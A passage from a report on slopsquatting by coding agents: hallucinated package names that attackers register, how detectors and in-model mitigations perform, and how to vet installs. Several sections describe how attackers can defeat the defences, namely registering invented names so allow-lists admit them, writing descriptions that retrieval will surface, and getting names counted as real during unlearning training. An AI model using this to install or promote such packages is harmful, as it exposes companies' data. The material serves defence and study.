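None of these reports describes the theft of a customer database, or a coding agent installing a malicious package under a name that a model had invented. The closest real case is PromptMink, in which an agent helped to add a malicious package, but the attackers had made up its name. A model did invent the name of the malicious package in Churilov's study, but nobody has reported a victim.

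The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that no hallucinated package has stolen a database password. A company that discovers a stolen password may never find out that a package took it. Even if it finds the package, the name alone will not show whether a model invented it or a person mistyped it. To tell, the company would need the agent's log from the time of the install, which may no longer exist. Companies also have little reason to publish these details.

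### How often agents add dependencies

How often a company is exposed to slopsquatting depends partly on how often its agents add new packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) measured this in 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Five coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, wrote them for 1,832 public repositories that each had more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

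Of the pull requests, 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency to a manifest. The share was 2.8% in Python and 6.1% in C#, but 0.2% in Go and 0.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript combined. The 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies, or about six each. Twist and Zhang attribute much of the variety among these dependencies to a few pull requests that set up new projects.

The JavaScript figure may be too low. The researchers' software found only nine pull requests that added dependencies, but those nine added 95, so it may have recognised new dependencies mainly when an agent created a whole package.json file and missed many cases where an agent added one line to an existing file. The software checked only the changed parts of each file, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have missed some cases.

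### An illustrative estimate

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often an agent's pull request would add an invented name that somebody has registered. The table starts with 10,000 pull requests, on the assumption that each one with a new dependency adds only one package. The 4% is rounded and comes from the lower part of the range that Churilov found for current models.

| Step | Rate | Result |
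|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that add a dependency | 1.3% | 130 |
| Invented names among the new dependencies | 4% | about 5 |
| Invented names that somebody has registered | 1.1% | about 0.06 |

At this rate, about one pull request in 175,000 would add such a name. Twist and Zhang took their sample from a dataset of almost a million pull requests, so about six in the full dataset would add one.

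The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of one package per pull request. Using the actual number of new dependencies, 10,000 pull requests would add about 795 packages. About 32 of those would have invented names, and on average 0.35 of those names would be registered, six times the first estimate. For Python alone, with a 5% hallucination rate and PyPI's registration rate of 1.3%, the estimate is about one registered name per 10,000 pull requests.

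The true figure could be higher still, because pull requests show only the packages an agent kept. An agent may install others while it works, to convert a file or run a test, and leave no trace of them in the project. Those packages can still run malicious code on the agent's machine. A company that uses a small open model may also get several times as many invented names.

Both the 4% and the 1.1% also leave out names that attackers registered before Churilov ran his models, because he counted those packages as real. The 1.1% covers only about six months, and people may register more of the names later.

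Other considerations would lower the estimate. The Python packages that agents added most often were well known, such as requests, numpy and pandas, and a model is unlikely to get their names wrong. Churilov's models also had no tools, while an agent can search the web or read a project's existing files before choosing a package.

The estimate also counts every registered name, whether or not the package is malicious. Churilov confirmed malware in one of the 25 registered packages. If that was the only malicious one, the first estimate falls to about one pull request in 4.4 million. The true rate could be higher, because he did not inspect 22 of the packages. A malicious package would still have to gain access to the customer database.

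These cases would probably not be spread evenly across companies. Attackers are likely to register the names that models invent most often, and copies of one skill file can expose many agents to the same name. Most companies might therefore never install a package registered this way, while a company whose agents all use the same faulty file could install it many times.

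## Telling a malicious package from a legitimate one

Churilov did not inspect most of the registered packages in his study, so he could not tell which of them were malicious. A company faces the same problem whenever an agent tries to install a package that nobody on the team knows.

### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

Checking that a package exists before installing it, the usual advice against slopsquatting, does not detect a malicious package, because the lookup succeeds once an attacker has registered the name. The check catches only unregistered names, and installing those would fail harmlessly anyway. It is still worth running because it keeps those names out of requirements.txt, where they could become dangerous if an attacker registers them later.

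Checking whether each imported name exists on PyPI can also reject correct code. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, had six models write Python for 189 ordinary tasks that relied mostly on well-known libraries. The only imported names missing from PyPI were dateutil and cv2, which are correct imports from the packages python-dateutil and opencv-python.

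A list that maps import names to package names solves this problem for imports, but the check should still flag an install command such as "pip install cv2".

Private packages cause false alarms too. In *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence* (2026), the developer Tim Schipper looked up 34 package names from install commands that his own agents had proposed in August 2026. The only one missing from the registries was a program he had written and never published. An early version of his script also mistook the words "installation", "both" and "binaries" for package names, and all three exist as packages. PyPI and npm have about five million names between them, so a name's existence is weak evidence that the package is legitimate.

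A package can also be real and harmless but not the one the user needs. A Python programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs tabula-py. The package called tabula formats plain-text tables, and Schipper found that its last release was in 2012. The package called haystack searches a computer's memory for data structures, while the popular framework for building language-model applications is haystack-ai. Installing the wrong package may do no damage, but the agent's script will fail, and the agent will have to choose again.

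### What the registry page shows

A package's age is one of the harder signals to fake, because an attacker cannot backdate its first upload. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which detectors that relied on easily forged details, such as descriptions, failed badly under simulated attack. Detectors that also used age performed much better.

An old or widely downloaded package can still be malicious. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on Python malware, mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials. It had been on PyPI since March 2021 when somebody discovered it in November 2024, and it had 37,100 downloads. A rule that trusted any package more than a year old, or any with more than 10,000 downloads, would have approved it. An attacker can also register an invented name and wait until the package is old enough to pass an age check. Being new doesn't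 prove that a package is malicious either, because every legitimate package starts out new.

Mirrors and scanners also inflate download counts, so a high count is weak evidence that a package is legitimate. A long list of releases is no better, since publishing another version takes little effort. Sudden changes in a package's code or author from one release to the next are more informative.

The maintainer's identity helps if the reviewer knows the person or organisation, but PyPI gives automated tools little information about maintainers. According to *Names Can Hurt*, PyPI's public data interface shows maintainers only to administrators, so a count of maintainers comes out near zero even for genuine projects. A trusted maintainer can also lose control of a package. Attackers compromised event-stream, an npm package with two million weekly downloads, and used it to steal the keys to Bitcoin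 wallets.

A package's author can link to any source repository, including somebody else's, so the link doesn't show that the package is legitimate. Comparing the package with the code in the repository is more useful. Li and colleagues cite research that makes this comparison because attackers often leave the malicious code out of the public repository.

### Names that resemble nothing

Many detectors look for names that are close to popular package names. The simplest detectors count the character edits separating two names, which works for a misspelling such as bz2fiel for bz2file. Counting edits works less well when an attacker reverses the parts of a name, as in nmap-python for python-nmap, or uses a related word, such as bzip for bz2file.

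Comparing the meanings of names catches more of these, but it also flags many legitimate packages, because packages that do similar jobs tend to have similar names. Li and colleagues report that one such detector wrongly flagged 80% of legitimate packages. A later system, ConfuGuard, reduced this to 28% by adding 15 rules about package metadata, such as whether the package has a distinct purpose or a well-known maintainer.

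*AgentGuard* searches for the package that a new one might be imitating, then compares their size, files, dependencies and code. This can expose a small credential stealer that imitates a large library, but it depends on finding the right original. If a model invents a name for a phone-number utility and the name doesn't resemble that of any existing package, *AgentGuard* has no original to compare the new package with.

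A filter that flags names within two edits of a real package's name would have missed 86.6% of the invented Python names in the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, which is a serious gap in detecting slopsquatting.

### What the code does and what it is for

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular legitimate packages. Install scripts were a strong warning sign. 72% of the malicious versions used them for the attack, while an earlier study found them in only 2.2% of npm packages. But some widely used tools, including husky and prisma, also need install scripts, and npm 12 now blocks these scripts by default, which gives attackers a reason to put their code elsewhere.

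Attackers on PyPI may already be moving malicious code out of setup.py. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) found the malicious code in setup.py in 38% of the 92 packages its detector caught in spring 2025, compared with 68.6% in an earlier study.

Scanning the code has a more basic difficulty. A scanner can see that a program reads an environment variable and opens a network connection, but the nightly export script does both when it logs in to the customer database. Malware that steals the password may use the same functions. Guo and colleagues call this the gap between capability and intent, and it largely explains their results:

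| Tool | How it decides | Malicious versions caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| GENIE | Requires strict evidence of an attack | 46.1% | 99.8% |
| GuardDog | Traces data from where it is read to where it is sent | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| SocketAI | Asks a language model to judge the code | 44.4% | 98.2% |
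| IntelGuard | Gives a language model similar known malware for comparison | 93.8% | 98.2% |

SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini. A coding agent that reads an unfamiliar package before installing it does much the same job as SocketAI. A newer model might do better, but the comparison between the two systems suggests that giving the agent examples of known malware would help.

Detectors trained on old malware can also become less effective. One detector caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023, because attackers' code had become simpler and looked more like ordinary software.

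A scan also covers only one version of a package at one moment. The owner can add malicious code in an update, and PyPI's rules allow a new owner to take over the name of an unmaintained project. The package's own files may never contain malicious code, as in PhantomRaven and PromptMink, where the harmful code was in a dependency. Installing only the files that passed the scan protects against later updates, but not against code that those files download when they run.

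### Two detectors for hallucinated packages

Two detectors from 2026 look names up on PyPI and then use other information to try to judge the packages that exist.

The detector by Hillah and colleagues reads the import statements in a Python program, drops the standard library and looks up the remaining names. A list of 15 common import names prevents errors such as the one with cv2. If a name is missing, the detector also checks whether a real package is one edit away. If the package exists, the detector checks whether it first appeared in the last 180 days and has other signs of a hasty registration. Each finding has a starting probability that the package is hallucinated or belongs to an attacker:

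| Finding | Starting tally (for : against) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from PyPI, with a real name one edit away | 99 : 1 | 0.99 |
| Missing from PyPI | 98 : 2 | 0.98 |
| Recent, with a single release | 4 : 6 | 0.40 |
| Recent, with no author name | 3 : 7 | 0.30 |
| Recent, with a description of one word or none | 2.5 : 7.5 | 0.25 |

The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both. The two numbers are the parameters of a Beta distribution. Each confirmed case adds one to the first number, and each false alarm adds one to the second. One false alarm for a missing author name lowers the estimate from 3/10 to 3/11, or 0.27. Twenty false alarms would lower it to 3/30, or 0.10. If several findings apply, the detector uses the highest probability.

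Hillah and colleagues call the detector calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities should match how often it is right. But they chose the tallies for existing packages by judgement rather than from data.

The detector was tested on 1,734 programs. Two thirds came from the ordinary tasks and the rest from prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries. With the PyPI lookup alone, 95.6% of its alarms were correct and it caught 88.1% of the programs that contained a hallucinated package. Adding the checks on existing packages lowered the share of correct alarms to 91.5% and did not change the share of programs caught.

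These figures are of almost no use for judging malware detection, because the researchers counted a package as hallucinated only if it was missing from PyPI. By that standard, a PyPI lookup is always right and any alarm about an existing package is wrong. The checks on existing packages raised ten alarms, all about two packages, pyzenith and chartcraft. The researchers did not judge either to be malicious, and neither was in a public database of known malicious packages. The prompts had asked for these libraries by name, so the models may not have invented the names. A system that blocks packages at a probability of 0.5 would have let both through, since the estimated probability was 0.30.

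Raj and Sahu's detector, from *Names Can Hurt*, also begins with a lookup. If a name is missing, the detector checks a list of 24 import names and tries the matching package instead. This order is a safeguard because if an attacker registers cv2, the lookup succeeds and the detector never uses the list to treat the package as a harmless import name.

Packages that exist go to a classifier called a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It uses ten features:

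- Eight describe the name: its length, its number of parts, digits, a letter repeated three times, promotional words such as "super" or "magic", generic words such as "helper", a "py-" or "python-" prefix, and its distance from the nearest of 15,000 popular names.
- Two describe the package: the number of maintainers and whether it has a GitHub link.

The classifier scored between 0.83 and 1 on a standard measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But each test included only 2 to 12 hallucinated packages, too few for a reliable result. In the two smallest tests, the margin of error ran from 0 to 1.

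The classifier may also be more complicated than necessary. The two features that describe the package carried 82% of the weight, and simply flagging every package with no listed maintainer and no GitHub link worked just as well. One possible reason is that many of the hallucinated examples did not exist and so had neither. An attacker could probably evade this rule by adding a link, but Raj and Sahu did not test forged metadata. They also warn that the classifier wrongly flags new legitimate packages, sometimes for months.

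In the main experiment, the classifier flagged existing packages 90 times. Of these flags, 36 were for the old package pil, and others were for tabula and haystack. The flags were useful if the model meant Pillow or tabula-py, but they were not evidence of malware, and the researchers did not check every flagged package.

Neither team tested its detector on known malicious packages, so nobody knows what share of real slopsquatting packages either detector would catch. Raj and Sahu used simulated attacker packages, but only to confirm that the list of import names would not approve them.

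### How many alarms are real

Even a detector with a good catch rate can produce mostly false alarms, because malicious packages are rare. Suppose agents add 1,000 new dependencies, of which 5 are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of malicious packages but wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- malicious packages flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- legitimate packages flagged: 995 × 0.05 = 49.75
- share of alarms that are real: 4.5 ÷ 54.25 = 8.3%

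The company gets about 54 alarms, and only four or five of them are for malicious packages. If the detector's misses are independent, there is also about a 41% chance that it misses at least one of the five malicious packages.

The high scores in laboratory tests can be misleading for the same reason. Almost half the packages in the test by Guo and colleagues were malicious. The next table applies the error rates from that test to the same 1,000 dependencies.

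| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 4.5 | 24.5 | 16% |
| IntelGuard | 4.7 | 14.7 | 24% |
| Both must agree | 4.3 | 4.0 | 52% |

In the test, 97% of GuardDog's alarms were correct, but only 16% would be correct here. Requiring two different tools to agree removes most of the false alarms while missing few additional malicious packages. These estimates may slightly overstate the number of false alarms, since popular packages tend to set off more of them than ordinary ones.

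Detectors usually perform worse on live registries than in the laboratory. An early version of the detector by Montaruli and colleagues caught about 95% of malicious packages in the laboratory but 69% on PyPI. They then ran an improved version on about 91,800 releases that appeared on PyPI over 37 days in 2025. Of these, 216 (0.24%) were malicious, about half the rate in the example.

| Limit on wrongly flagged releases | Malicious releases caught | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
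|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 9,348 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 83% | 961 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 173 | 53.2% |

At the strictest setting, about half of the detector's alarms were correct, but it missed more than half of the malicious releases. PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for this work. They introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms.

*MalGuard* (2025) reports a much better result. Its detector flagged 144 of 64,348 packages on PyPI, and 113 of those 144 were malicious. The other 31 were test demos and pranks, which a company would lose little by blocking. But the researchers reviewed only the flagged packages, so the result does not show how many malicious ones the detector missed.

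### When agents add packages faster than people can review them

If a reviewer spends half an hour on each alarm, the 54 alarms in the example take 27 hours. At the rate that Twist and Zhang found in public repositories, agents would add 1,000 dependencies in about 12,600 pull requests. That is a lot of pull requests for a small company but not for a large one with many agents. The count also excludes packages that agents install only temporarily. Indirect dependencies add to the reviewer's workload, since the average npm package relies on 79 others, according to research that Guo and colleagues cite.

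A reviewer who has found 11 flagged packages in a row to be harmless may not look closely at the twelfth. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes analysts who faced more than 4,000 false alerts a week and says such overload leads organisations to switch their tools off or make them too permissive.

The agent has to wait while someone reviews an alarm, because a warning after installation may come too late. Waiting removes much of the speed the company wanted from the agent.

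False alarms may do less harm when a company screens packages for its coding agent than when PyPI screens them for everyone. Wrongly blocking a package on PyPI harms its author and all its users. If a company wrongly blocks a phone-number utility, the agent can often use a package the company already trusts or write the function itself. A company may therefore be able to accept a stricter detector than a registry could, as long as the agent does not respond to the refusal by inventing another package name.

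## Reducing invented names inside the model

A company would have fewer unfamiliar packages to inspect if its model invented fewer names. Researchers have tried to do this by giving models better information, changing how they choose each word, and retraining them. They tested nearly all of these methods on small open models with at most 16 billion parameters, so the improvements may be larger or smaller in the commercial models behind most coding agents.

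### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues tried three methods on two models from their larger study, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B.

Retrieval means looking up relevant information and adding it to the prompt. The researchers took the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI and had Llama 2 write questions that each package could help answer. This gave them 65,000 short statements linking a package to a subject. For each new request, their program added the five statements closest to it in meaning, so the prompt contained the names of some real packages.

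Self-checking means asking the model whether the packages it has just named are valid. If it labels one invalid, it has to answer again without that package, up to five times.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected examples. The researchers removed the invented names from their earlier results and fine-tuned the models on the 560,000 valid responses that remained.

| Method | Mention rate, DeepSeek Coder | Mention rate, CodeLlama |
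|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning gave DeepSeek Coder a lower rate of invented package names than any OpenAI model in the same study, but it also made the model much worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, the share it solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, a loss most companies would not accept in exchange for fewer invented names. CodeLlama's score fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. *PackMonitor* reports a much larger drop for CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%, and also reports that the fine-tuned models often did not follow formatting instructions.

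Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, which had classified most names as valid in the earlier recognition test. GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate model in that test, with precision and recall of 0.89 on its own names, where 1 is perfect. Even a model this accurate would reject many real packages. If 4 of every 100 names are invented and the model classifies 90% of both invented and real names correctly, it will reject 3.6 invented names and 9.6 real ones.

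*Names Can Hurt* warns that a model checking its own answer is prone to the same errors it made when writing it, and that a similar model is not much better as a checker. The recognition test only partly supports this. GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama judged other models' names slightly better than their own, but GPT-3.5 judged them slightly worse than its own.

### Seven methods compared

Djire and colleagues compared seven methods on their eight small open models. They used 4,000 requests (1,000 for each of their four languages) that GPT-4o mini had written from descriptions of popular packages.

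Five of the methods change how the model picks its next token, a piece of text that is usually a word or part of one. At each step, a model gives every possible token a probability, and ordinary sampling picks one at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. The table shows results averaged over all 32 combinations of model and language.

| Method | How it works | Average mention rate |
|---|---|---|
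| Retrieval | Adds information about five packages from the registry to the prompt | 18.1% |
| Greedy decoding | Always picks the likeliest token | 25.6% |
| Self-checking | Has the model criticise and revise its list, up to five times | 25.6% |
| Nudging | Lets a second model choose when the first is unsure | 26.5% |
| Ordinary sampling | Picks at random, as described above | 29.7% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a stronger model rates higher than a weaker one | 29.8% |
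| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Applies DoLa's comparison only where the model is uncertain | 33.8% |
| DoLa | Favours tokens that become likelier between the early and late stages of the model's calculation | 38.0% |

Retrieval gave the lowest average rate of invented names, but it raised the rate in JavaScript from 23.4% to 36.1%. It cut the average rate from 22.2% to 11.5% in Python, from 35.1% to 11.7% in Ruby and from 38.2% to 13.3% in Rust. Djire and colleagues write in their abstract that retrieval lowered the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations, but their detailed results show a reduction in 24.

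They suspect a problem with the npm index or the way they searched it. Their retrieval drew on the whole registry, while the 2024 experiment used only popular packages. The npm registry also has several times as many packages as PyPI. *PackMonitor*, which reports a much smaller increase in one of its own Python tests, suggests that extra information can make a model overconfident. Nobody has tested either explanation.

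In the tests for *PackMonitor*, retrieval also made responses 10–70% slower, and self-checking made them 5–94% slower. Self-checking lowered the mention rate in all five models, by between 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points.

### Recommending fewer packages

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model's answers are useful, because a model that recommends no packages cannot invent any. *PackMonitor* reports that CodeLlama's mention rate fell from 6.3% to 1.3% when retrieval was combined with self-checking. But the model named only 231 packages instead of 1,004, so it may have achieved much of the improvement by leaving out useful suggestions.

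Djire and colleagues therefore added a usefulness score. They wrote each request from the description of one real package, so they knew at least one suitable answer. They compared that description with those of other packages in the same language and put the closest matches on a reference list. The score combines two measures:

- precision = recommended packages on the reference list ÷ all recommended packages
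- recall = recommended packages on the reference list ÷ all packages on the reference list
- usefulness = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference list has five packages and the model recommends four, two of which are on the list. Precision is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, and recall is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, which gives a usefulness score of 44%. If the model recommends nothing, the score is zero.

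Djire and colleagues found that greedy decoding had the highest usefulness score with every reference list they tried, and that it lowered the mention rate by about four points. They conclude that it gives the best balance on average. However, their usefulness comparison seems to leave out retrieval, which had a much lower mention rate, so greedy decoding may not be a better choice than retrieval.

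The scores are hard to interpret. The average was 15.5% when only the original package counted as correct and 4.3% when the reference list had ten packages. Part of that drop is automatic because a model that recommends three packages can't cover a list of ten. A package with a similar description also may not do the job. Djire and colleagues then used the packages in the model's own code for the same task as the reference list. The average rose to 21.0%, but this score partly measures how consistent the model is.

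Some methods also damaged the code. With nudging, 29% of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's Rust programs had syntax errors. Self-checking worked less well when the models wrote complete programs instead of lists of packages, because it increased the number of both invented and real names. This matters for coding agents, which mostly write programs.

### When the prompt contains a false name

The methods that only change how the model picks tokens give little protection when the prompt itself contains an invented name. Djire and colleagues collected 1,000 such names for Python and 1,000 for JavaScript, reused them for Ruby and Rust, and told the models to install and use them. Their abstract reports a largest increase in the mention rate of 45 percentage points, but their detailed results include larger ones, up to 74 points for Gemma 4B in JavaScript, from 14.6% to 88.6%.

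Greedy decoding made little difference in most cases, which is unsurprising because a name in the prompt is likely to be the model's most probable answer. Retrieval or self-checking had the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, with retrieval generally better for weaker models and self-checking for stronger ones. Retrieval cut Gemma 4B's rate in Python from 77.2% to 11.4%, the best result in the test. But in Ruby, even the best method for each model left rates between 55% and 87%.

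### Restricting the model to names on a list

*PackMonitor* describes a program of the same name that stops a model from completing any package name that is not on a list. When the model writes "pip install" in a block of code, the program begins to restrict which token can come next. It sets a token's probability to zero if adding that token would produce text that no name on the list begins with. It allows a name to end only if the full name is on the list.

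For example, suppose the list contains only phonenumbers, psycopg and psycopg-pool:

| Text so far | Possible next token | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip install phone | numbers | Yes | It completes phonenumbers |
| pip install phone | -format | No | No name on the list starts with phone-format |
| pip install phone | a space | No | The list has no package called phone |
| pip install psycopg | -pool | Yes | It completes psycopg-pool |
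| pip install psycopg | a space | Yes | psycopg is a complete name on the list |

The real list had 706,618 names from PyPI. PackMonitor converts it in advance into a finite automaton, which records what can follow each partial name. Building the automaton takes about four seconds, but the program can save it and reload it in under a tenth of a second.

In tests on five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, PackMonitor reduced the rate at which each model mentioned invented packages from 3.3–8.4% to zero. The method guarantees this result as long as the program recognises the install command. Responses took 7–28% longer, an increase of 0.06 to 0.58 seconds.

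The models' HumanEval scores did not change, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because PackMonitor acts only on install commands, which HumanEval problems don't call for. A more relevant test would check whether the models still recommended the right packages. In the paper's example, a model asked for Protocol Buffers, a data format, starts to write google-protobuf, although the real package is protobuf. Once the model has written "google-", it can no longer write protobuf and has to complete the name of another real package that starts with "google-", so the agent would install a package it does not need.

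PackMonitor also does not cover every way an agent can add a package. The researchers tested it only on pip commands in chat responses, not on requirements files or complete coding agents. The program ignores install commands in ordinary sentences. Many agents send commands to the harness in a structured format instead of a code block, so PackMonitor would have to recognise that format too.

### Training a model against its own inventions

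In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefit of fine-tuning without making the model worse at programming. Their method, adaptive unlearning, trains the model on its own answers and treats each part of an answer differently.

The model first answers a set of programming requests and lists the packages it would use. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of the PyPI index and sorts the tokens into real package names, invented package names and everything else. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a total made up of three penalties, or losses:

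total loss = 1.00 × loss on real names + 1.25 × loss on invented names + 1.00 × loss on all other text

The losses on real names and on other text fall as the model becomes more likely to produce that text, while the loss on invented names falls as the model becomes less likely to produce them than it was before training. The loss on an invented name changes the model less once that name is improbable. This makes the method safer than simply training the model to get invented names wrong, which can damage its other abilities.

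The model trains on the same answers several times before it generates new ones. When a request no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords the request and the process continues. The rewording is meant to keep the model from learning only to avoid certain names in response to certain wordings. Without it, the hallucination rate on test requests stayed above 10%.

| Model | Mention rate before | Mention rate after | Coding score before | Coding score after |
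|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite (16B) | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The smaller model lost none of its average coding ability, a clear improvement on the 2024 fine-tuning. The larger one lost about four points. The researchers suggest it did so because it uses only part of its network for each token, which spreads the training unevenly, but they did not test this explanation.

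The test was small and fairly easy. The researchers trained the models on 20 requests, chosen for producing many invented names, and tested them on 40 rewordings of the same requests. The results show that the improvement holds when requests are reworded, but not that it extends to new programming tasks. A simpler method, which trains the model directly against its invented names, also did well, lowering the smaller model's hallucination rate to 7.2% with almost no change in its coding score.

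The lookup also doesn't check whether a package is needed. For a request about Python web servers, training led the model to suggest uvicorn and wsgiref instead of the invented names wsgi and asgi. But wsgiref comes with Python, so the model learned to recommend a package that doesn't need to be installed.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) has a similar aim. For each request, its method separates the real packages in the model's answer from the invented ones, then searches for a change to the model's weights that keeps the real packages and suppresses the invented ones.

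### Who can use these methods

Most companies use commercial agents and can't change the models inside them. The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | What it requires | Can a customer of a commercial agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Adding text to the prompt | Usually |
| Self-checking | Asking the model another question | Usually |
| Greedy decoding | Control of the temperature setting | Only if the product offers it |
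| Nudging, contrastive decoding, DoLa and its variant | Token probabilities and, for some, the model's internal calculations | No |
| PackMonitor | Changing token probabilities at every step | No |
| Fine-tuning, adaptive unlearning, model editing | Changing the model's weights | No, unless the provider offers it as a service |

The companies that make the models could use any of these methods. A company that runs an open model on its own machines could too, and it has more to gain because small open models invent more names. But adaptive unlearning takes a lot of computing power, and whoever uses it would have to repeat it for each new model. The researchers did not have the resources to try it on a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

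For commercial agents, the most practical form of retrieval is to make the agent search before it downloads anything. Spira and colleagues recommend changing the download tool so that it works only after a search, and showing the model example plans that search before downloading. Customers can also instruct the agent to search first, but it may not comply. Even then, a search can return an invented name that somebody has copied into a README, as happened with huggingface-cli.

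### When an attacker has registered the name

Several of these methods depend on a list of real packages, and an attacker can get a name onto that list by registering it. If an attacker registers `<invented-name>` and a company then updates PackMonitor's list from PyPI, PackMonitor will allow the model to write that name. The measured hallucination rate will stay at zero because any name on the list counts as valid.

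In Churilov's study, people had registered only about 1% of the invented names, so PackMonitor would block nearly all of them. But like a simple existence check, it would allow the few names that attackers have registered, because a fresh copy of the registry includes them.

An old copy of the list gives better protection because it cannot contain names that attackers registered later. However, it also blocks every legitimate package published since then. *PackMonitor* recommends regular updates to keep up with new packages, but these updates would also add the attackers' names.

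Retrieval can be even more vulnerable because it could suggest a malicious package whose name the model would never have invented. If the system searches the whole registry, as in the experiment by Djire and colleagues, an attacker can write a description that closely matches a common request. The 2024 version is harder to exploit because the attacker's package would first have to become one of the 20,000 most popular.

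Adaptive unlearning can make the problem worse if an attacker registers an invented name before training. The program then sorts the name with the real packages, and training makes the model more likely to recommend it. Spracklen and colleagues say in *LLM Ghostbusters* that nothing in the process would reveal the mistake, so the copy of the registry must be checked for such packages first. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same weakness if the attacker registers the name before the researchers filter their examples.

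This does not affect greedy decoding or self-checking, because neither consults the registry. A model may still classify a name as invented after an attacker has registered it, but it may also accept the name, as CodeLlama usually did.

Reducing the number of invented names is still useful if it happens before attackers register them. Attackers have less reason to register a name that a model no longer produces. This protection is incomplete, because older models may still produce the name and copied instruction files may still contain it.

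PackMonitor can also use a company's own list of packages, which an upload to PyPI would not change. In the 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues considered a list of known good packages more effective than a copy of the registry, but called it a blunt solution because somebody has to keep checking and updating it.

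## Vetting dependencies before they are installed

Even a model that invents few package names will sometimes suggest one that an attacker has registered. Before any of a package's code runs, a company therefore has to decide whether its agents may install that package.

### Where the check has to be

When an agent installs a package, the model writes a command and the harness passes it to the package manager, which looks up the name, works out the dependencies, and downloads and installs the files. Both pip and uv, a newer Python package manager, can run a package's code while they are still working out the dependencies. According to Astral, which develops uv, a package available only as source code may not list its dependencies in advance, so uv has to build it to find them, for instance by running setup.py. Even creating a lockfile can therefore run an attacker's code.

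A check is reliable only if it runs before the package manager processes the package. The harness can run a pre-install check that reads the command and can block it, or a private registry can supply only approved packages. A pre-install check usually has access only to the command, while a private registry receives a request for every package, including indirect dependencies. Bagmar and Saraf point out that audit tools such as pip-audit and npm audit come too late because they run after the package manager has chosen the packages.

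Bagmar and Saraf list three requirements for a secure install. The package must come from a trusted source, it must be the one the developer needs, and the version must have no known, unpatched vulnerability. A slopsquatted package usually meets the first and third requirements, since it comes from PyPI or npm and nobody has reported a vulnerability in it. Controls that check only sources and versions will therefore let it through.

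### A vetting procedure

Suppose an attacker registered `<invented-name>` on PyPI four months ago. The package formats phone numbers correctly, but it also steals environment variables. The agent writing the customer export now asks to install it.

| Question | Answer for `<invented-name>` |
|---|---|
| Does the project need a new package? | Probably not, since the script only has to put phone numbers into one format |
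| Does the intended project's own documentation give this name? | No, because there is no project apart from the PyPI page |
| Who publishes it, and since when? | An unknown account, for four months |
| What does the code do? | It formats phone numbers, but also reads environment variables and contacts a web address |
| Who approves it? | A named developer, who rejects it |
| How is it pinned? | It isn't; an approved package would get an exact version and a hash |

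Answering the first two questions takes a few minutes and is enough to stop this install. If all the customers are in one country, a short function can format their numbers. If not, the company may already use a package that can do it.

To answer the second question, the reviewer should find the intended project without relying on the agent's answer or the registry page, because the attacker wrote the registry page. For example, Hugging Face's own instructions would have shown that huggingface-cli was the wrong name. Somebody else's README is not enough, since Alibaba's contained the false command. A project's own site can also be wrong, as with the faulty llms.txt files, so the reviewer should also check that the project's source code builds a package with that name. Some small, genuine packages are documented only on their registry page, and for those the reviewer has to rely on the later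 questions.

For the third question, Park recommends looking the package up in several registries, including mirrors and private ones. A mirror adds no information, because it copies whatever is on PyPI. A private registry is more informative if somebody has to approve each package before adding it.

The reviewer can read the code safely by downloading the file from the registry's website and unpacking it. Fetching it with pip is riskier because pip may run setup.py. The review should include the package's dependencies, because the PhantomRaven and PromptMink packages had their harmful code in dependencies.

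An agent can collect most of this information, but a person should check the answer to the second question, because a model that has hallucinated a package name can also generate a convincing reason for using it.

### Approved lists and private registries

A company can avoid repeating this work for every install by keeping a list of approved packages and blocking everything else. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, such a list stopped all installs of invented names.

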